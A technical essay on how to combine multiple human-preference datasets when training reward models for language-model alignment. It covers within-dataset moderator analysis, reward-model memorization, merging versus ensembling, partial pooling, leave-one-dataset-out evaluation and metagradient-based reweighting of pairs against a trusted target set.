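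Testing one moderator at a time can attribute another moderator's effect to it. *Use of multiple covariates in assessing treatment-effect modifiers* gives the example of a cancer drug that works only after the cancer has spread. If older patients more often have cancer that has spread, the drug will seem to work better in older people. Including both features in the model addresses this problem. Five datasets are too few to do that, but thousands of individual pairs are often enough.

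### Comparing pairs within datasets

Medical reviewers who obtain each patient's records can compare different kinds of patients within the same trial. Fisher, Carpenter and colleagues (2017) show how much this can matter in *Meta-analytical methods to identify who benefits most from treatments*. They reanalysed trials of a programme that sent stroke patients home early with support, to see whether it shortened hospital stays more for patients who had a carer.

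Trials with a larger share of carers showed a smaller benefit (P < 0.001). But within trials, the reduction in hospital stay was about 6.6 days larger for patients with a carer, although this difference was not quite significant (P = 0.077). A third common method pools patients with carers and patients without carers separately, then compares the two results. This mixes across-trial and within-trial evidence, and here it showed no clear difference (P = 0.39).

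Inferring something about individuals from group averages in this way can produce ecological bias. Suppose one preference dataset has everyday prompts and 20% expert labels. The effect of caution is 0.4 among its non-experts and 0.1 among its experts, averaging 0.34. A second dataset has medical prompts and 80% expert labels. Everyone values caution more there, with effects of 1.0 among non-experts and 0.7 among experts, averaging 0.76. Comparing the averages suggests that experts value caution more than non-experts do, although they value it less in both datasets.

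Pair-level data let the analyst estimate the two patterns separately. Let m be 1 if an expert labelled the pair and 0 otherwise, and let m̄ₖ be the share of expert labels in dataset k. Leaving length aside,

$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \big[\beta_k + \gamma\,(m_{ik}-\bar m_k)\big]\,z_{ik}, \qquad \beta_k = \beta_0 + \delta\,\bar m_k + u_k$$

The coefficient γ is estimated only from comparisons within datasets and is −0.3 in the example. The coefficient δ is estimated from comparisons between datasets and is +0.7. Subtracting each dataset's mean from m separates the two, and *Meta‐analysis using individual participant data* recommends this technique for trials. The analyst can instead estimate γ in each dataset and average the estimates, which gives each dataset's estimate its own standard error.

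Few medical reviewers rely only on comparisons within trials, even when they have individual patients' records. Of the 82 meta-analyses that Fisher and colleagues checked, 2 did so, 19 mixed comparisons within and between trials, and 54 didn't explain their method well enough to tell. Developers of reward models usually have the individual preference pairs, so they have less excuse for not making comparisons within each dataset.

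A dataset contributes nothing to the estimate of γ if the moderator never varies in it, so UltraFeedback can't show how human labels differ from GPT-4's. Comparisons within a dataset can also mislead if experts and non-experts wrote different prompts.

### What reward models memorize

A reward model can pick up features of how a dataset came about, even when nobody gives it those features as inputs. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied this with about 57,900 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 English-language pairs from Community Alignment. They trained a small reward model, built on a language model with 1 billion parameters, 25 times on each dataset. Each run left out a different fifth of the users, so every pair belonged to the training data in 20 runs and to the held-out data in 5. Their measure of memorization is

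$$\text{memorization} = \overline{P}(\text{correct} \mid \text{pair in training}) - \overline{P}(\text{correct} \mid \text{pair held out})$$

where "correct" means agreeing with the user's choice. They then fitted a second model to predict memorization from features of the pair and its user, and calculated how much each group of features contributed to the predictions.

In PRISM, the identity of the models that wrote the responses contributed most (0.45 on average), followed by how strongly the user preferred the winner (0.25) and the length and complexity of the responses (0.20). The reward models had learned to score certain models' styles highly. On unseen pairs, they did much worse when the user had preferred the response from the model that was usually less popular.

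This shortcut was not available in Community Alignment, where one model wrote every response. There, strength of preference came first (0.47) and user characteristics second (0.19). The user effect came mostly from people with no more than a secondary education, whose choices the reward models predicted poorly unless the models had trained on them. Education may not be the moderator, however, because roughly nine in ten of these users joined in a second wave of recruitment, which the builders ran to reach less educated people. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or topics, and they suspect that how the users were recruited matters more than their schooling. It isn't possible to tell from these data, because education and recruitment wave almost coincide.

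Length and complexity contributed more than twice as much to performance on unseen PRISM pairs (0.36) as on training pairs (0.15). The reward models apparently applied a rule that longer is better to new pairs and memorized the exceptions in the training data. Similarly, they generalized well to pairs in which the user preferred a compliant answer but had to memorize those in which the user preferred a refusal.

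These are associations, and five held-out runs per pair give noisy estimates. The team also trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on held-out pairs was highest after one (65% against 63% in PRISM, 72% against 69% in Community Alignment). A reward model stopped at that point would probably memorize less. A smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results, but nobody has repeated it on a merged mixture, where the responses and labels also differ by source.

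Model identity also carries some real information about quality. The reward models ranked PRISM's 21 models in much the same order as the users did, and some of those models presumably do write better answers. An analyst could use PRISM to check how much model identity distorts an attribute coefficient. The responses to a user's opening message come from several models, but those later in the conversation all come from the one the user liked best. The analyst could estimate the effect of caution separately for the opening and later turns. If the effect is smaller in the later turns, part of the opening-turn effect probably came from other differences between the more and less cautious models, though later turns may also differ in topic.

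### When the prompts and the standard change together

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, explain why such problems are hard to fix after the data has been collected. They model the prompt and its two responses as a treatment, as in a drug trial, and the label as the outcome. For a reward model to predict how someone would judge a pair they never saw, the data must meet two conditions in particular. No unrecorded factor can influence both which pairs people see and how they judge them, and the data must vary enough to separate one feature's effect from another's.

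Both conditions often fail when users write their own prompts. Medical experts ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon and may also like jargon more than other people do. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to give higher scores to jargon in answers to medical questions, whoever asks them.

HH-RLHF has one set of prompts with labels for helpfulness and another, meant to provoke harmful answers, with labels for harmlessness. Other researchers had added artificial labels that judge each set by the opposite standard. For their main experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used this data to build training sets of 30,000 examples that varied in how often the standard matched the type of prompt. At 100% the data is like the original HH-RLHF, and at 50% the standard is unrelated to the type of prompt. Every reward model received the standard as an input. The table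 compares a plain model with an adversarial one, which is trained to avoid encoding clues about which standard applies.

| Training examples where prompt and standard match | Plain model, mismatched tests | Adversarial model, mismatched tests | Plain model, matching tests | Adversarial model, matching tests |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 60.0% | 63.7% | 60.9% | 66.3% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 61.3% | 63.7% | 67.9% |
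| 90% | 55.9% | 58.9% | 64.2% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.5% | 64.1% | 68.4% |

With complete matching, neither model, not even the better-designed one, could predict much about how someone focused on helpfulness would judge a provocative prompt, because the data contained no such judgements. When 10% of the examples were mismatched, the adversarial model's accuracy on mismatched tests rose from 53.5% to 58.9%. Accuracy on matching tests was highest when the training data was most lopsided, so an ordinary held-out test set would not have revealed the failure.

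The experiment was easier than a real case in one respect, because the models were given the standard each annotator was using. The added labels were also artificial, and the models were small networks on top of a frozen language model. Still, the result suggests a cheap precaution for anyone collecting data from two groups, having each group label some of the other's prompts.

Correlated attributes cause a milder version of the same problem. In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar labelled responses from UltraFeedback using a formula that gave instruction-following three quarters of the weight and truthfulness one quarter. They varied the correlation between the two qualities in training, then tested on pairs where one response was better on one quality and worse on the other. Accuracy on these pairs fell from 64.5% with no correlation to 59.7% at a correlation of 0.6 and 57.8%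 at 0.9, but it barely changed on pairs like those in training. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63.

### Artefacts, context and values

After finding a moderator that explains a disagreement, the developer still has to decide whether the disagreement reflects an artefact to correct, context that the reward model should take into account, or a difference in values.

The same preference can have different causes. Suppose that annotators in one dataset reward long answers far more than those in another. If those annotators were paid per label and had no time to read, and the preference disappears when the same people work slowly, it is an artefact. The developer should correct it, for instance by using the effect the regression predicts for careful labelling. The identity of the response model and the recruitment wave also produce artefacts, to the extent that they affect the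 score but not the quality of the answer.

If the same people want long explanations of code but short replies to factual questions, the difference comes from context, and correcting it would remove useful information. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give a similar example, in which a summary should be more concise than a story. A reward model takes the prompt as input, so it can learn such differences if the training data covers both tasks. But if the relevant context isn't in the prompt, as when annotators are told to judge only harmlessness, the developer has to supply it as an additional input. Otherwise the reward model will average over the different standards.

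If two groups still disagree after labelling carefully under the same instructions, they may have different values. The regression can estimate each group's preference, but it can't show that either one is wrong.

Movva and colleagues found that Arena's voters tend to reject refusals, while HH-RLHF's annotators tend to choose them. The two datasets differ in their prompts, instructions and people. To test whether the people explain the conflict, a developer could recruit people like Arena's voters to label a few hundred of the HH-RLHF pairs under the original instructions. If the recruits chose refusals as often as the first annotators did, the prompts or instructions would explain the conflict. If they still rejected refusals, and did so reliably when shown the same pairs again, the conflict would be a disagreement between people about when a chatbot should refuse.

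## Training one merged reward model or several

A meta-analytic average gives one number for caution and another for length, but a reward model must score any response to any prompt, so a developer still has to train one. The usual approach is merging, which trains one model on all the pairs. Ensembling trains a separate model on each dataset and combines their scores, usually by averaging them. Partial pooling, a compromise between the two, trains a shared model with a correction for each dataset and keeps each correction small unless the data clearly support a larger one.

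In simple statistical models, ensembling predicts better than merging once the datasets differ by more than a certain amount. Most preference datasets probably differ by much more than that, yet merging has mostly done better in experiments with real reward models.

### When ensembling should win

Guan, Parmigiani and Patil (2019) worked out the theory in *Merging versus Ensembling in Multi-Study Machine Learning*. They assume that the predictors' coefficients vary from study to study, as in a random-effects meta-analysis, and compare the prediction error of one regression on the merged data with that of an average of separate regressions for each study.

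In the simplest case there is one predictor with variance v, random noise with variance σ², and a large number of studies with n observations each. The two methods do equally well when the between-study variance τ² is

$$\tau^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{(n-2)\,v}$$

Merging is better below this transition point and ensembling is better above it. If σ² and v are both 1, the transition point is 0.01 (τ = 0.1) for n = 102 and 0.0001 (τ = 0.01) for n = 10,002. It falls as studies get larger because each separate regression becomes more reliable.

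The covariance formulas in the paper show where the transition comes from. For K studies and a normally distributed predictor centred on zero, the variance of the estimated coefficient is approximately

$$\text{merging: } \frac{1}{K}\left[\tau^2\left(1+\frac{2}{n}\right)+\frac{\sigma^2}{nv}\right] \qquad \text{ensembling: } \frac{1}{K}\left[\tau^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{(n-2)v}\right]$$

Merging gives more weight to studies in which the predictor varies more. Those studies contain more information about the coefficient, so this weighting reduces the error from noise. But the uneven weights increase the error from real differences between studies.

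The transition point determines which method is better, but the formulas also show that the difference in this case may be too small to notice. With n = 102, choosing the wrong method raises the variance by at most about 2%, whether τ is zero or very large. With n = 10,002, the increase is at most 0.02%.

The choice matters more when the datasets differ in size. In the eight-dataset RLHFlow mixture, merging weights each dataset by its share of the pairs. Differences between datasets then add about 0.26τ² to the variance of a single attribute coefficient, compared with 0.125τ² if all eight count equally. If every pair were independent and informative about the attribute, the transition would come at a τ of about 0.01 log-odds, or a quarter of a percentage point in the win rate. Real disagreements are almost certainly larger. However, the advantage in this example comes from the weights, so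 a developer can get nearly the same benefit from one merged model by reweighting its loss so that each dataset counts equally.

Guan and colleagues also tested the theory on real data, predicting cholesterol from gut bacteria. When they split one Chinese study into parts, the estimated heterogeneity was far below the transition point, and merging predicted better. When they trained on a Chinese and a European study and tested on a third, the estimate was above the transition point, and ensembling predicted better. Both results matched the theory, but two training studies are too few to estimate heterogeneity precisely, and the test study had only 32 samples from 13 women.

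#### Boosting

In *Multi-Study Boosting*, Shyr, Sur and colleagues (2022) extended the result to boosting, which builds a prediction in many small steps, each fitting what the earlier steps left unexplained. They proved that a transition point also exists for boosting with linear components. In their simulations, the ratio of the ensemble's error to the merged model's approached a value below one half as the differences between studies grew without limit. The gain was much larger than in the simplest case, probably because their studies also differed in the distribution of the predictors.

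Their application to breast cancer is harder to interpret. They trained on five studies to predict tumour size and concluded that merging should outperform ensembling, because the estimated heterogeneity was below the transition range of 0.020 to 0.026. But the estimate they print is 0.043, above the range. Merging did predict better for the method the theory covers, so either the printed estimate is wrong or the theory's prediction was wrong in this case. With regression trees, ensembling predicted better on the same data.

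#### What the theory assumes

The theory requires every study to measure the same outcome and the same predictors on the same scale. It assumes that coefficients vary randomly between studies, that these variations are uncorrelated across coefficients, and that the ensemble's weights are fixed in advance. The basic version also needs more observations than predictors in each study.

Reward models badly violate the last condition, since they have billions of parameters and are trained on thousands of pairs. Guan and colleagues discuss a similar case, ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero to handle more predictors than observations. With enough studies, they expect merging to work better regardless of heterogeneity, because the merged regression eventually has enough data to need little shrinkage, while each separate regression remains biased. Their argument may be a better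 guide to reward models than the transition point, although ridge regression is much simpler than a language model.

### An experiment with five preference datasets

The most direct test on reward models comes from Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*. They used the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF, conversations from OpenAssistant, answers to web-search questions from WebGPT, and comparisons of summaries. They sampled about 40,000 training pairs from each dataset, repeating pairs from the smaller ones, so differences in size didn't affect the comparison.

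One study trained a reward model on each of five datasets, then compared the average of the five models' scores with a merged model. Models trained on one dataset generally did worse on the others. Each cell in the table shows the average accuracy on the five test sets, with the calibration error in brackets. The last column shows the results for MORE, a method explained below.

| Language model | Separate models, each on its own dataset | Average of the five scores | Merged | MORE |
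|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 65.5% (0.036) | 54.9% (0.054) | 62.6% (0.054) | 63.3% (0.036) |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 65.4% (0.034) | 54.8% (0.069) | 64.0% (0.046) | 64.0% (0.037) |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 69.4% (0.033) | 58.2% (0.039) | 70.1% (0.057) | 70.3% (0.046) |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 70.9% (0.028) | 53.4% (0.047) | 70.9% (0.056) | 70.3% (0.050) |

These accuracies are averages computed directly from the five test-set figures. Some averages printed in the paper differ by up to 0.7 points.

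Merging lowered the smallest model's accuracy by about three points but did not lower the accuracy of the two largest. Averaging the scores was much less accurate at every size. The separate models in the first column are a demanding standard, because a developer could match them only by knowing which dataset each new prompt resembled and using that dataset's model.

#### Calibration error

Accuracy counts how often a reward model ranks the preferred response first. Calibration error measures whether its probabilities are right. Zeng and colleagues sort the predictions into ten bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

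$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m)-\text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model is 90% confident on half the pairs but right on 80% of them. On the other half, it is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05, about the same as for the merged models in the table.

An error of this size can matter when the scores guide a language model. A confidence of 90% corresponds to a score gap of 2.2, but an accuracy of 80% corresponds to a gap of only 1.4. At the penalty strength of 0.1 used in Dong and colleagues' experiments, the excess changes the relative probability of the two responses by a factor of about 3,300.

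Developers need to measure accuracy as well as calibration error, because a model that gave every pair a probability of 50% and was right half the time would have a calibration error of zero. The averaged scores for the 7-billion-parameter model have a lower calibration error than the merged model but are 12 points less accurate. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that well-calibrated reward models on the benchmark RewardBench 2 also tend to be accurate, but that the relationship is imperfect.

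### Why averaging the scores failed

Zeng and colleagues interpret the low accuracy of the averaged scores as a sign that the datasets' preferences conflict. Conflict probably contributes, since the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF reward different things. But accuracy could drop by a similar amount if the other models' scores were simply unrelated to the labels. If the model trained on the right dataset scores the preferred response half a standard deviation higher on average, its accuracy is 69%. Adding score gaps of the same size from four other models, all unrelated to the labels, lowers accuracy to 59%. In the actual results for the 7-billion-parameter models, accuracy fell from 69% to 58%.

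The averaged 13-billion-parameter models were right on only 46% of the summary pairs, significantly worse than guessing. Irrelevance alone can't explain this, so some of the other models must have tended to favor the summary that the labels marked as worse.

The theory assumes that every study contains information about every coefficient, so it doesn't allow for irrelevant models. But a reward model trained only on summaries was trained on no requests for help with a crime, so its score for a refusal is an extrapolation. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) provides some evidence that coverage matters. It trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback. Their accuracy depended partly on how well the training data covered the comparisons in the test set.

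Differences in scale make the problem worse. If four models prefer response A by 0.3 each and a fifth prefers B by 2, the average prefers B. The fifth model's gap may mean little on prompts unlike those it was trained on, even though a gap of 2 should be strong evidence in a Bradley-Terry model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) treats scores from different reward models as incomparable and converts them to ranks before averaging. Standardising the scores would help with differences in scale, but the average would still include models that are irrelevant to the prompt.

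A merged reward model can also adapt to the prompt, for instance by rewarding brevity in summaries and caution on dangerous requests. The linear theory leaves out this advantage because a merged regression must use one coefficient for everybody. Larger models can make more of these distinctions, which may be why merging didn't make them worse. Adapting to the prompt doesn't help when two groups judge responses to similar prompts differently.

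The test sets also favoured merging. They came from the same five datasets as the training pairs, so the experiment can't show how either method would do on a sixth dataset.

### Reweighting the datasets during training

Zeng and colleagues wanted to keep the merged model's accuracy and improve its calibration. They describe a reward model as a shared reward r* plus a drift r̃ for each dataset i:

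$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\tilde r_i(x,y)$$

Ordinary training raises the score gap between winning and losing responses, and it enlarges the drifts along with the shared part. Their method, multi-objective reward learning (MORE), tries to limit this by changing each dataset's weight from batch to batch. Each batch contains 16 pairs from each of the five datasets. The algorithm calculates the gradient gᵢ for each dataset, meaning the direction and size of the change that its pairs call for, and picks non-negative weights that add up to one and make the combined change as small as possible:

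$$\lambda = \arg\min_\lambda \Big\| \sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i \Big\|^2$$

To save computation, it chooses the weights using only the final layer's gradients, then applies those weights to the loss for the whole model.

Suppose two datasets would change the final layer in unrelated directions, one by twice as much as the other. The method then gives a weight of 0.8 to the dataset with the smaller change and 0.2 to the one with the larger. If the two changes point in opposite directions, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and the final layer doesn't change at all. A dataset therefore loses influence when it would make a large change in a direction the others don't share. Like the robust weights for outlying datasets, this reduces an outlier's influence even when the outlier is right. The method also never estimates the shared reward and the drifts separately, so the result is still a merged model, with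 different weights.

On the helpful and harmless test sets, MORE halved the calibration error of the 7-billion-parameter model, from 0.028 to 0.014, while accuracy barely changed (72.4% and 72.3%). Across all five datasets the error fell less, from 0.057 to 0.046, and the separate models were still better calibrated.

The team then used the reward models to train the chatbot Alpaca. Alpaca wrote four responses to each prompt, and the team trained it on the highest-scoring one. GPT-4 preferred the chatbot trained with MORE in 45% of comparisons and the one trained with ordinary merging in 32%, with ties in the rest. Results were similar for the two smaller reward models.

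The paper attributes this to better calibration, but calibration can't be the whole explanation. Picking the best of four responses depends only on how they are ranked, so halving every score would change the calibration error a great deal without changing any choice. MORE must therefore also have changed how the model ranked some responses, in ways that didn't show up in average accuracy. The experiment used one training method and GPT-4 as the judge, so it is encouraging but limited evidence.

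### Newer experiments

Several experiments since 2025 also favour training on combined data, though none exactly repeats the comparison by Zeng and colleagues. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied training in rounds, with new preference data in each. Training a reward model on the data from all rounds worked best. Ensembling the reward models from different rounds, or averaging their parameters, did no better than using only the latest data. But the data came from successive rounds of one process, so the rounds probably disagreed less than datasets from different sources would.

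*Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) tested models that make decisions instead of scoring responses, comparing one trained jointly on all the data with combinations of a general model and four specialists. Averaging the separate models' probabilities kept 26% of the gains on the specialist skills, while using whichever model was most confident kept 54%. This fits the idea that models irrelevant to a given skill dilute the average.

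*BaseReward* (2025) trained reward models for images and text on each of eleven datasets separately, and also on seven of those datasets merged. On benchmarks with images, the best single-dataset model averaged 74.0% and a merged model averaged 81.0%. On text benchmarks, the merged model scored 74.8%, below the best single-dataset model's 76.9%. The comparison is approximate because the separate and merged models may not have started from the same language model.

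Ensembling did help in one part of that study. Averaging two merged models, built from different language models but trained on the same data, raised the image result from 81.0% to 82.6%. The training data included every kind of pair, so neither model was scoring unfamiliar prompts. Weighting the models by validation accuracy gave only 81.2%.

Merging can also hurt small datasets. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025) held the data for judging generated videos fixed and added data for other tasks. The reward model got better at the other tasks and steadily worse at judging videos. Zeng and colleagues avoided this problem by making their datasets the same size, which most developers don't do. Merging might do worse in a mixture dominated by one source than it did in their experiment.

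### Partial pooling

Neither merging nor ensembling is the best choice in the linear theory. Guan and colleagues point out that a correctly specified mixed-effects model, which estimates the average coefficients and the differences between studies together, will generally be more efficient than both. For preference data, the equivalent is a reward model with a shared part and a correction for each dataset k:

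$$r_k(x,y) = r_0(x,y) + d_k(x,y)$$

The idea is not new. *Optimal Multitask Linear Regression and Contextual Bandits under Sparse Heterogeneity* (2023) credits Theodoros Evgeniou and Massimiliano Pontil, in 2004, with a penalty that pulls each task's parameters towards common ones. Suppose the only correction concerns caution, and d_k adds δₖ points for each unit of caution. Training then minimises

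$$-\sum_k \sum_{i\in k} \log\sigma\big(r_k(x_i,y_{w,i})-r_k(x_i,y_{l,i})\big) + \sum_k \frac{\delta_k^2}{2\tau^2}$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, summed over all pairs. The second term penalises the corrections, and τ sets its strength. If τ is near zero, the penalty keeps the corrections close to zero, and the result is the same as merging the datasets. If τ is very large, the penalty has almost no effect, and each dataset gets its own caution coefficient. Most training code averages the loss over N pairs instead of summing it, and the penalty must then be divided by N too. With several attributes, each can have its own τ.

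#### How far the estimates move

For a single coefficient, the result is close to a formula that statisticians call shrinkage:

$$\tilde\theta_k = \hat\mu + \frac{\hat\tau^2}{\hat\tau^2+s_k^2}\,(\hat\theta_k-\hat\mu), \qquad \tilde\theta_E = 0.30 + \frac{0.18}{0.18+0.04}(-0.60-0.30) = -0.44$$

Dataset E keeps 82% of its distance from the random-effects average. The other datasets in the caution example move less.

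| Dataset | Own estimate | Standard error | Share of distance kept | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 95% | 0.77 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 95% | 0.58 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.20 | 82% | 0.46 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.05 | 99% | 0.10 |
| E | −0.60 | 0.20 | 82% | −0.44 |

Merging would give all five groups the same value, about 0.27, which has the wrong sign for E's annotators. Partial pooling moves E's estimate toward the others because some of the difference is probably due to chance, but the estimate still reflects the annotators' preference against caution.

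The amount of shrinkage depends on τ, which is hard to estimate precisely from only five datasets. As τ increases across its 95% interval, from 0.29 to 1.58, E's pooled estimate moves from −0.30 to −0.59. The estimate stays negative, so uncertainty about τ affects the strength of E's preference more than its direction.

Partial pooling would hardly change an estimate from a dataset with 100,000 informative pairs, because the standard error would be so small. It is therefore most useful for small datasets and for attributes that appear in few pairs. UltraFeedback has plenty of pairs for estimating the effect of length, but perhaps only a few dozen that differ in a rare attribute such as dialect. Data from the other datasets can improve the estimate for dialect.

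#### From one coefficient to a neural network

A developer could use the same language model and final layer for every dataset, and add a small layer for each dataset's correction. All the pairs would then help train the shared part, so no model would have to score kinds of prompts that were missing from its training data. The penalty on the corrections is hard to choose, because a τ of 0.42 for caution doesn't directly determine how far the network's weights should vary. The developer could penalise how much each correction changes the scores on pairs that differ in caution, which is in the same units as τ, or try several penalty strengths and keep the one that predicts best on datasets left out of training.

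Choosing how much to pool the datasets requires data separate from the data used to fit the models. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) proves for a linear model that the ideal amount of partial pooling is never worse than full pooling or separate fits, but also shows that estimating that amount from the same data can fail. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) offers a form of partial pooling that adapts to how similar the tasks are and limits the damage from outlier tasks.

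An additive correction also doesn't handle differences in noise well. Noisier labelling shrinks every coefficient, so the correction would have to offset part of the shared model's coefficient on every attribute. A separate scale for each dataset would be simpler if the groups share most of their values.

#### A test on individual raters

No published experiment seems to have trained a reward model with partial pooling by dataset, but *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) tested partial pooling by rater. It started with a reward model trained on PRISM, a dataset in which people also rated responses from 0 to 100. The method leaves the reward model unchanged and converts its score into each person's rating using an individual slope and offset, both shrunk towards the average by the formula above.

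Separate conversions for each of 1,394 people had 7.0% less prediction error on held-out ratings than a single shared conversion, and shrunken conversions had 8.6% less. Shrinkage helped most for people who had given few ratings. Shrunken conversions beat the shared one from about five ratings per person, while separate conversions without shrinkage needed about 20 to match it.

Most of the gain came from the offsets, which alone reduced the error by 7.5%. An offset cancels out when the same person compares two responses, so this part of the gain wouldn't carry over directly to preference pairs. Accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3% because each person's conversion only stretches and shifts the scores, which doesn't change their ranking. A correction d_k that depends on the response could change the ranking, which could improve or harm accuracy.

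However, the method gave about 28% of people worse predictions than before, and Raj warns that people from under-represented groups may lose most if they have few ratings. In a different test, on predicting how coherent a response was, the method more than doubled the error with two of four starting models. Partial pooling is statistically sound, but a developer still has to check that it works with a particular reward model.

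### Holding out whole datasets

The best way to choose between the three methods is to leave out one dataset at a time, train on the others and test on the one left out. This measures how well a reward model predicts preferences from a source it hasn't seen, which is what most developers need to know. An ordinary test set of random pairs from the training datasets can't measure that. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) makes the same distinction. A test set from the training source shows whether a model has learned that source's preferences, while one from another domain shows whether what it learned is still useful when the prompts and responses change.

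Related datasets should be held out together. If a developer holds out UltraFeedback but trains on UltraFeedback-Binarized, the test is nearly meaningless. In the eight-dataset RLHFlow mixture, holding out all four GPT-4-labelled datasets as a group leaves five independent tests instead of eight.

For each test, all three methods should start from the same language model and use the same pairs. The ensemble takes the least compute to test, because the developer can train each dataset's model once and then average all but the held-out dataset's model. With eight datasets, this requires one pass through all the pairs, compared with seven for merging. The developer should try merging with equal dataset weights as well as with weights by size, since otherwise the ensemble might win only because of its weights. The partially pooled model has no correction for a dataset it hasn't seen, so it has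 to use the shared score r₀. A useful second test is to estimate the correction from a few hundred of the held-out dataset's pairs and test on the rest.

The developer should compare the methods within each held-out dataset before averaging. Suppose merging beats ensembling by 3, 1, 2 and 4 points on four datasets and loses by 2 on a fifth. The average advantage is 1.6 points, but its 95% interval runs from −1.3 to 4.5. Five datasets are too few to show which method is better in general, but they can show that merging fails on one source, which the developer should investigate. The developer shouldn't compare raw accuracies across datasets, because 65% may be close to the maximum for a dataset whose annotators often disagree.

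Calibration also needs to be checked on each dataset separately. If the reward model is overconfident by the same factor everywhere, dividing all its scores by a constant corrects this without affecting accuracy. Raising the penalty η in reinforcement learning has the same effect on the optimal policy, which depends on the reward r only through r/η. But if the reward model is overconfident about safety and underconfident about coding, no single constant can correct both, and training will give safety too much weight and coding too little. This problem may not show up in a single calibration error computed over all the data.

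No published study appears to have run this test on all three methods. Until then, merging with deliberately chosen dataset weights seems the best default for a large reward model. A developer with trusted labels from the intended users can tune the weights to fit those labels, as Driss and colleagues do. Partial pooling is worth the extra work when the datasets have similar prompts but their annotators clearly disagree, because a merged model then cannot distinguish the groups.

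## Learning the weights from a trusted target set

A developer can also weight each training pair by whether it helps the reward model predict a small set of trusted preferences, called the target set, regardless of how precise or unusual the pair's dataset is. If the intended users are pharmacists, a few hundred of their choices could determine how much each of several hundred thousand public pairs counts. Driss and colleagues call this dataweighting. Unlike random-effects weights, dataweighting has been tested on real reward models in published experiments, and the results are promising.

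### How a target set changes a weight

Each pair i gets a weight wᵢ that multiplies its Bradley-Terry loss ℓᵢ. Training for T steps on the weighted loss produces a reward model with parameters θ_T(w). The developer wants the weights that minimise the loss L′ on the target set:

$$\min_{w \ge 0}\ L'\big(\theta_T(w)\big), \qquad \text{where training reduces } \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

Nobody can try every combination of weights, so the algorithm calculates a derivative, which shows how the target loss would change if a pair counted slightly more. For a single training step of size ε, the derivative is

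$$\frac{\partial L'}{\partial w_i} = -\varepsilon\; g' \cdot g_i$$

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the pair's loss and g′ is the gradient of the target loss. When the two gradients point in similar directions, giving the pair more weight lowers the target loss.

Suppose a reward model has only one coefficient, for caution, which starts at zero. The cautious answer wins 65% of the target pairs but 50% of the training pairs. The target gradient is −0.15, and a training pair's gradient is −0.5 if the cautious answer won and +0.5 if it lost. Pairs of the first kind therefore gain weight, and pairs of the second kind lose it. If the weights start at 1 and move by equal amounts, they settle at 1.3 and 0.7, where the cautious answer wins 65% of the weighted data. The pairs with a weight of 0.7 may contain no mistakes, since they lost weight because they were more common in the training data than in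 the target set.

*Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) calculates weights in this way at every training step and explains why a target set is needed. Among methods that use only the training data, some treat a high loss as a sign of a wrong label, while others treat it as a sign of a rare group that deserves more weight. When the data has both problems, these methods have no way to tell which interpretation is right. MORE, the reweighting method described earlier, has the same limitation because it compares the datasets' gradients only with each other.

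In one of their tests, 40% of the labels in a set of small photographs were corrupted in a way that favoured one category. Learning the weights from ten correctly labelled images per category raised accuracy from 60% to 87%. In another test, with labels changed at random, their method scored 86.9% and random weights scored 86.1%. Some of the benefit of reweighting can therefore come from disturbing the training, so random weights are a useful control.

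### Following the effect through training

Looking at a single training step can mislead, because later steps can cancel or amplify a pair's effect. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) showed how to calculate the derivative through thousands of steps, called the metagradient. The calculation works backwards from the target loss and needs the model's state at every step. Storing every state would take too much space, so their algorithm stores a few and reruns parts of the training to recreate the rest. For 1,000 steps, it can work with roughly 30 stored states and the equivalent of four training runs.

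They also found that ordinary training settings often give infinite or useless metagradients. In an image classifier, changes such as scaling down the final layer's output fixed this but slightly reduced accuracy.

Driss and colleagues save more computation by dividing each training run into segments, usually ten. With 155,577 pairs in batches of 128, a run has about 1,215 steps, so a segment has about 120. After the reward model trains on one segment, the algorithm measures the target loss, works backwards through that segment and adjusts the weights. Training then continues from the current model. At the end of the run, the algorithm resets the model to its starting point and trains it again with the improved weights. Segments only about one step long gave much worse results, which may explain why some earlier attempts at reweighting failed.

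In several of these experiments, each adjustment was a fixed 0.1 up or down. Each pair appears once per run, so its weight would take at least ten runs to fall from 1 to zero. Small adjustments make sense because the derivative is reliable only near the current weights. *MAGIC* (2025) predicted the effect of removing 1% of the training data almost perfectly, but was less accurate for removing 20%.

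#### A weighting rule for new data

A separate weight for every pair can't be applied to pairs that arrive later. Driss and colleagues therefore also learned a rule that calculates a weight from the text. An existing model turns the prompt and each of the two responses into 1,536 numbers that represent their meaning. The rule combines these 4,608 numbers, written φ, linearly and converts the result into a positive weight:

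$$w_i = \log\big(1 + e^{\,a\cdot\phi_i + b}\big)$$

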